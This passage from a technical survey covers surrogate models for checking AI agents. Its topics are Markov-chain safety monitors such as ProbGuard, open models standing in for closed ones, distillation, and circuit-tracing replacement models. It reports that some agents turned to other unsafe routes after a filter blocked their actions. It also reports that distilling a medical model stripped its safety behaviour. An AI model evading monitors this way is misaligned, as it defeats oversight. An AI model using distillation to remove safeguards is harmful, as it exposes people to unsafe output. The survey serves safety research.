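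Thirty recorded runs of this agent would include about six unsafe ones. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 39% for the true rate, and fitting a chain doesn't narrow it. If an analyst fits the chain to finished runs by plain counting of transitions, the chain's probability of going from the start to an unsafe ending equals the share of those runs that ended unsafe. This holds even if the agent behaves nothing like a Markov chain, because the fitted chain visits each state as often, on average, as the recorded runs did.

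A chain is therefore unnecessary for estimating the overall failure rate. It is useful for other questions, such as how risky the current state is partway through a run, or how a different step limit would change the risk. In the example, the chance of an unsafe ending within ten steps is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 0.13. These answers do depend on whether the chain has the right states.

### ProbGuard

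Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a chain to warn that an agent is heading for an unsafe state. They learn it as follows:

1. Take yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, from the safety rule. If a household agent must not leave the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.
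2. Run the agent and record the answers at each step. Each combination of answers is a state, so three predicates give at most eight.
3. Count the moves from each state to each other state.
4. Add one to the count of every move that is possible in principle, then divide by the total for the starting state. A possible move that never occurred in the recordings therefore keeps a small probability.
5. Stop if every state has had enough visits. Otherwise, record another run and repeat.

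The stopping rule in step 5 gives a PAC guarantee, for which the analyst chooses an error ε for the final probability and a confidence 1 − δ. The rule uses a conditioning number B, which limits how much an error in one transition can grow in the final probability. In the worked example, B would have to be at least 10. Each state needs (1.1 × B)² times as many visits as it would take to estimate its own transition probabilities to within ε.

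A guarantee with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. In driving, the state changes so rarely that B reached 10 million or more, so Wang and colleagues turned to a weaker guarantee for a single failure probability, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires the same 185 runs to estimate one failure rate by counting failed runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task in their experiments, so none of the chains has a guarantee.

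### How well the warnings worked

During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. Wang and colleagues first tried this on Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a violation, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead. Three of these warnings came less than a second ahead, and there were no false alarms on safe drives. A threshold of 0.7 gave warnings up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but the extra time was useless because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

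The household agent ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns compare each setting with the runs that had no monitor.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Halt, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
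| Halt, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn the agent, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that halted runs at random would prevent the same share of bad outcomes as it lost of good ones. The chain does only slightly better. Warning the agent works better than halting it, though this also depends on how well GPT-4o-mini responds.

Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard for five collections of recorded runs, mostly from coding and customer-service agents. They had no hand-written predicates, so they used each action as a state. Even with the best of 20 settings for each collection, the rebuilt version predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.64, against 0.82 for their own method. They credit this partly to better states, but their automaton also has one state per action, so the difference more likely comes from their classifier, which also uses message lengths and error rates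 in each state. If so, the action labels omit much of the evidence that a run is failing.

### Letting a language model choose the states

Someone has to write ProbGuard's predicates for each kind of task. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The model reads all the recorded runs, proposes categories for the actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and then labels every step with a pair of categories.

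An automata-learning algorithm called Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It first arranges the runs in a tree, where they share a branch until their labels differ. It then merges nodes if what follows them looks statistically similar. Two steps with the same label can therefore remain separate states if different steps tend to follow them.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried this on a security-testing agent, with 20 runs of at most 20 turns for each of twelve tasks. Two of the chains had 41 and 57 states. Each task gave at most 400 steps, or about seven visits per state in the 57-state chain, so the individual probabilities are rough. A smaller language model that used the chains for guidance at every step succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with one of 60 without them. The chains clearly contain useful information about the tasks, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did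 not compare the chains' probabilities with new runs, and no later stage catches labelling mistakes.

### Testing whether a chain fits

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, group similar steps into states by clustering, fit a chain that ends in success or failure, and accept it only if it passes two tests:

- **Timing.** A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts.
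- **Memory.** The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the chain with one that also looks at the previous state. It rewards a better fit to the data and penalises extra parameters.

The second test, which uses the AIC, is essential. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next state depended on the last two states, it rejected all of the chains, while the timing test rejected none. If a chain fails, Tran-Truong and Le recommend splitting the runs into more uniform groups, choosing different features or using a richer model. They advise against drawing conclusions from the chain in the meantime.

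They also fitted Markov chains to half of the runs from seven simulated agents and predicted the other half. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. Because Markov chains had generated all of these runs, the experiment shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one, but it is not evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains.

### Exact checking of an agent without memory

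A memoryless model fits an agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, ensure this by putting only the current state in the prompt. They start from a given model of the environment, ask the language model for an action in the first state, add every state that the action can lead to, and repeat for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of failure.

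One test was a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. Four of the five small language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its policy could reach only four squares and the goal is six moves from the start.

The result is exact only for the given environment model, prompt and random seed. The method also must query the language model in every reachable state. A small model that reasons before answering took over four hours on the 17 states of the ice grid, and ran out of time after five hours on a simple stock-trading task.

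### Agents remember

The main objection to modelling agents as Markov chains is that most agents keep a record of the whole run in their prompt, while a Markov chain assumes that only the current state affects what happens next. As with chains built from hidden states, one state can cover histories with very different risks, such as one failed login and three failed logins. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results, and their PAC guarantee doesn't cover it.

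The usual reply is that the Markov assumption applies to the states, which can be defined to include the relevant history. An analyst can make "one failed login" and "three failed logins" separate states, and Alergia can find such distinctions automatically. Finer distinctions require more data, however. With 24 labels there are 576 possible pairs of consecutive labels, and with ten visits to each of two states, even failure rates of 20% and 60% are hard to tell apart.

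Cho and colleagues measured the uncertainty about the next action of SWE-agent, a coding agent, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely actions. The uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the last label, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. The last label accounts for most of the reduction, but the one before it removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. The runs contain roughly 111,000 steps, which is enough data for this improvement to outweigh the AIC's penalty for the extra parameters. A chain on single labels would therefore fail Tran-Truong and Le's memory test.

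The labelling may explain part of this. Half of the labels in these runs are the same label, which marks the message returned after an action, so the last label often doesn't show what the agent just did. Labelling each action together with its result, as ATLAS does, would avoid that.

A longer history didn't help predict failure. When Cho and colleagues used the last two labels to measure how unusual each step was, the average AUC fell by 0.02. Conversations show a similar pattern to the coding runs. According to *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), the latest turn has by far the most influence on whether a language model repeats a behaviour, but earlier turns also have an effect.

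Behaviour can also shift over a run even if the agent ignores its history. In most collections, Cho and colleagues found a more varied mix of actions early in a run than in the middle. A chain with fixed probabilities averages over these phases.

### When the model, prompt or tools change

A chain describes one combination of language model, prompt, tools and tasks. Cho and colleagues tested what happens when the language model changes, using three sets of customer-service tasks, each with recorded runs from four models. An automaton built from one model's runs could follow another model's runs for an average of 96% to 99% of their length before meeting an unfamiliar transition. But when they trained a failure predictor on one model and applied it to another, the average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.79, with a worst case of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The possible moves stayed nearly the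 same, but their probabilities and meaning changed. In the worked example, changing a transition's probability from 0.02 to 0.03 raises the failure rate by half without altering the diagram of the chain.

A new tool is easier to notice than a new prompt, because it produces labels that are not in the chain, which a new prompt may not do. Tran-Truong and Le give a formula that estimates, without new runs, the effect of changing one transition. If one percentage point of "continue" in the example becomes failure, the formula predicts an 8-point fall in the success rate, while the exact fall is 7.3 points. But the analyst has to know how the new prompt changes the transition, and only new runs can show that. Reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 30% takes about 290 runs of each version.

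A monitor can itself change how an agent behaves. ProbGuard adds its warning to the agent's prompt, but it learned its chain from runs without warnings and doesn't update it afterwards. After the first warning, the chain still describes how the agent behaves without warnings. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a case where this kind of reaction mattered. A filter stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but the agents turned to other unsafe routes. In most settings, they finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation.

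## Using one language model in place of another

A Markov chain of an agent's actions is easy to check because it leaves out nearly everything the language model writes. A surrogate that is itself a language model can keep much more of the target's behaviour, but it has far too many states for a model checker. It therefore has to offer some other advantage, such as being open when the target is closed, taking less compute to run, or consisting of parts that a person can interpret.

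### An open model in place of a closed one

Outside the large AI companies, researchers who study the internals of language models have to use open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how far an explanation of one model carries over to another, including closed models such as GPT-4o. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions about short passages that the model must answer with "true" or "false". For each question x, they computed the log-odds of the two answers:

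ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x).

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1, its log-odds are 2.2. Sentences were deleted from the prompt one at a time, and the resulting drop in log-odds was recorded as the deleted sentence's attribution. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.2 to 0.4, its attribution is 1.8.

Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of fidelity. Each is an r², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line function of a second set accounts for.

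- **Prediction fidelity** compares the two models' log-odds over all questions.
- **Attribution fidelity** compares their attributions over all deletions.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares internal measurements, such as how much attention each sentence receives or how far a deletion moves the model's final internal vector.
- **Cross-level fidelity** compares an internal measurement of the surrogate with the target's attributions.

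Measuring prediction and attribution fidelity requires only the models' answer probabilities, which some providers of closed models supply. Measuring mechanistic fidelity requires access to the internals of both models, while cross-level fidelity requires access only to the surrogate's. The eleven models were four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues measured the internals of five of them, the four Qwen models and the smallest Llama model.

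| What they compared on BoolQ | Median r² across pairs |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Attributions | 0.451 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change | 0.201 |
| Surrogate's attention against the target's attributions | 0.002 |

Models that give similar answers therefore often depend on different sentences. Measurement noise explains little of this difference, because repeated measurements of the attributions agreed with an r² of at least 0.913. The median for attributions fell to 0.168 when Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences. The pair that agreed most, two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, reached 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions.

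The internal measurements suggest that the models differ in the direction a deletion moves their final internal vectors. Each model's log-odds depend on how far its vector points along a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false", and a deletion changes the answer mainly by moving the vector along that direction. The same deletion tends to move two models' vectors by similar amounts, but it may move one along its model's true-false direction and the other across it. Attention weights agree closely between models but barely indicate which sentences affect the answer.

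### How correct answers inflate prediction fidelity

Two models can have similar log-odds just because both usually answer correctly. Suppose each model's log-odds average 4 when the right answer is "true" and −4 when it is "false", and vary around those averages independently of the other model's, with a standard deviation of 2. If half the right answers are "true", r² is 0.64, even though the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated within each group. Attributions avoid this problem because they compare each question with a shortened copy of itself, so the effect of the right answer largely cancels.

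When Chlenski and colleagues grouped the questions by correct answer, most of the gap between predictions and attributions disappeared. For "true" questions, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For "false" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed better than predictions. But this comparison includes only log-odds of one sign, and that narrower range tends to lower r² by itself.

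A surrogate can have a high r² and still give different answers from the target. If its log-odds are always exactly 3 higher than the target's, r² is 1, but the two models disagree whenever the target's log-odds lie between −3 and 0. An analyst who cares about the answers should also report the agreement rate.

### What an open model can support

An open model can still help find the part of a prompt that most influences another model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In a third of the questions, one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer. On these, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether its choice of sentence was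 right.

An analyst could use such a surrogate to shortlist sentences that might make a closed model misjudge a document, then check each one by deleting it from the closed model's prompt. This saves queries, since testing every deletion takes about nine runs per BoolQ question. The surrogate provides much weaker support for claims about the closed model's internals. Finding that an internal vector controls refusals in an open model only suggests a hypothesis about the closed one, which someone with access to its internals would have to test.

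The effects of a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) also transfer poorly. On 400 harder questions about whether one statement follows from another, better prompts raised the models' average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the prompts' effects on individual answers correlated only weakly between models (r² = 0.092). A safety instruction that works on an open model therefore needs a separate test on the closed one.

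All of these experiments use questions with a few fixed answers. Open-ended text has no single pair of answers to compare, so it would need a different score. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide probabilities. Estimating them by repeated sampling would often be impractical, because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30, and at 30 the less likely answer appears about once in ten trillion samples.

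### A copy trained on the target's outputs

Training a surrogate on the target's answers might make it behave more like the target. Jahan and Sun (2025) tried this with Meditron-7B, a medical language model, in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent Meditron-7B 48,000 medical questions and trained LLaMA-3 8B, an open general-purpose model, on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. They then gave harmful medical requests to Meditron-7B, to the surrogate, and to the original LLaMA-3 8B. An automatic classifier judged whether each response was unsafe.

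| | Meditron (teacher) | LLaMA-3 before training | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to 50 handwritten requests | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Unsafe responses to 5,000 generated requests | 49% | 48% | 65% |
| Similarity to the teacher's answers on harmless questions (BERTScore) | – | 0.495 | 0.416 |
| The same, by another measure (cosine similarity) | – | 0.320 | 0.348 |

Jahan and Sun conclude that the copy gained the teacher's medical ability but lost its safety behaviour. Their evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss. The copy's answers were less similar to the teacher's than the untrained model's were by one measure, and only slightly more similar by the other.

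The unsafe rates also need some caution, because the classifier must have flagged many responses that Jahan and Sun counted as refusals. Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the handwritten requests, yet the classifier marked 66% of its responses as unsafe. The difference between the models is more informative than the rates, and it appears in both sets of requests.

The loss of safety behaviour is to be expected, because the training questions were all harmless and gave the copy no examples of how Meditron refuses. A decision tree has the same problem if its training data cover only the states the original controller visits. To study refusals with a copy, an analyst would have to train it on harmful requests and the target's responses to them.

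The copy was also of little use for finding Meditron's failures. The classifier judged Meditron's responses unsafe for 33 of the 50 handwritten requests and the copy's for 43. Its verdicts on the two models differed for 10 requests, so the copy was unsafe on all 33 requests where Meditron was. But a request on which the copy was unsafe had a 77% chance of being one on which Meditron was too, compared with 66% for a request picked at random.

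### Similar scores, different outputs

Even when a copy scores as well as its target, the two may produce different text. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of this in *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*. They left the original model unchanged, rather than training a smaller one, and trained a small module that replaces common phrases of two to four tokens with a single input vector, so that the model has less to process. They trained the module to bring the model's next-token probabilities closer to those it gives for the full text.

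For Llama-3.1-8B, the module shortened Wikipedia text by more than a third. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 13.4 to 13.8, but the most likely next token stayed the same at only 79% of positions. For the three other models tested, it stayed the same at between 70% and 77% of positions.

Perplexity can hide these differences because it measures how well the model predicts the text, not how closely it matches the original model. Some of the changed tokens were probably near-ties, but changing even one of those can alter the rest of a long answer. If each token had an independent 79% chance of matching, all 20 tokens in a run would match about 1% of the time.

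A teacher and a distilled student with equal benchmark scores could differ in the same way. If the student rarely does something, an analyst has to compare the two models' individual outputs on the relevant kind of prompt before concluding that the teacher rarely does it too.

### A replacement built from interpretable features

An analyst with white-box access can replace parts of the target and keep the rest. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at Anthropic. Each layer of a transformer usually contains an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes the MLPs hard to interpret. The method replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder, a network with millions of units called features. Only about a hundred features are active on any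 one token, and many respond to something a person can name.

Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ W_{k→l}·a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ l,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k and the matrix W_{k→l} converts them into a contribution to layer l. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_l and the true MLP output, with a penalty for active features.

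The replacement model uses these estimates in place of the true MLP outputs. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion weights, on a narrower set of prompts about agent memory. The two figures are not comparable because the prompts are so different.

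Errors can build up from layer to layer. The transcoder was trained on the original model's internal states, but in the replacement model it receives states that its own errors in earlier layers have changed.

### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at every layer and token. Adding these errors back as constants makes the replacement's output identical to the original's. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors at their recorded values, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions form a graph that a researcher can follow from the prompt to the output.

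*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match is exact only on that prompt. Suppose that on that prompt an MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder estimates 4.2, so the error term is 0.8. On another prompt, the MLP might output 3.0 and the transcoder 3.5. Adding the old error term gives 4.3, which is further from the MLP's output than the transcoder's estimate alone.

Even on the original prompt, the replacement model may reach the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing internal values in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one example, the original model appeared to contain "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer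 transcoder's graph omitted this interaction.

Some outputs depend mostly on parts of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained. When a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, attention may carry the information that B is correct, but the graph does not show why the model attended to B. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled text were error terms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with an earlier kind of circuit, where removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

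A graph can support a narrow claim, such as that a certain feature causes a refusal on a certain prompt. To confirm the claim, a researcher suppresses the feature in the original model and checks whether the refusal disappears. But a graph can't show that something is absent, such as any influence of an intention to deceive on an answer, because the error terms or the attention weights might carry that influence.

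### Later replacement models

According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented circuit tracing for open models. Others have improved the transcoders. The original training method controls the number of active features only indirectly, through a penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per token, shared across the layers. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the unexplained variation in the MLP outputs from 32.2% to 27.1%, with 360 active features per token instead of 452. Most of the improvement came from fixing the number, since an equal quota for every layer reached 27.6%. In the hardest middle layers, the equal quota left more than 40% unexplained, and sharing reduced that by less than two percentage points.

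Reproducing each layer more closely doesn't always bring the final output closer to the original's, because later layers may be insensitive to some errors and amplify others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active of the original neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the result. This replacement reproduced the layers less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. Part of this advantage may come from training the correction to match the model's final output as well as the individual layers.

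They also found that many transcoder features depend on the training run. In a transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second run from a different random start, and these accounted for 14% of all activations. Many of the features that recurred corresponded to single neurons of the original model. A researcher should therefore check that a feature also appears in a second run before basing a safety claim on it.

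*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a replacement that is a separate transformer with its own attention layers. Most of its weights are zero, so each part has few connections to follow. "Bridges" translate between its internal values and those of an existing dense model. Training switches the computation from one model to the other at a single point and penalises any change in the dense model's output. A close match after one switch does not guarantee that the sparse model would match the dense model when run alone.

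### Programs decompiled from small transformers

A short program can replace some small transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate transformers into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions, another averages the values there, and others transform values or turn them into scores for the next token.

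The first step rewrites the whole transformer as a program. The rewrite is exact if a linear function can replace the model's normalisation steps. But the program needs a separate variable for each path through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The second step removes every part that has little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library.

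A four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the second step reduced to three lines. The short program averages over all the symbols to get each one's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and picks the symbol with the highest score.

Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It also works with shares, and its unit is the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 3/5 for opening brackets, 1/5 for closing brackets and 1/5 for the marker. The difference between the bracket shares, 2/5, is less than four times the marker's share, so another opening bracket is allowed. A closing bracket is allowed if there have been more opening brackets than closing ones, and the string may end if there have been equally many.

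Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the transformer's predictions at every tested position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the transformers on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and then tested them on strings of 51 to 150.

| Tasks | Transformer handled longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Transformer failed on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
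|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A person can check a three-line program for strings of every length, just as a model checker can check a DFA. But at the 90% threshold, the program may mispredict the transformer's output on one string in ten, which is too often to support a claim that the transformer rarely fails. Choosing the shortest program that passes also favours programs that follow the intended rule over those that reproduce the transformer's mistakes.

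The method produced no program for any of the six tasks on which the transformer failed on longer strings, so it works best where an analyst has the fewest failures to find. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks. One candidate is a program that copies earlier text, and researchers have already found a similar mechanism in real language models.
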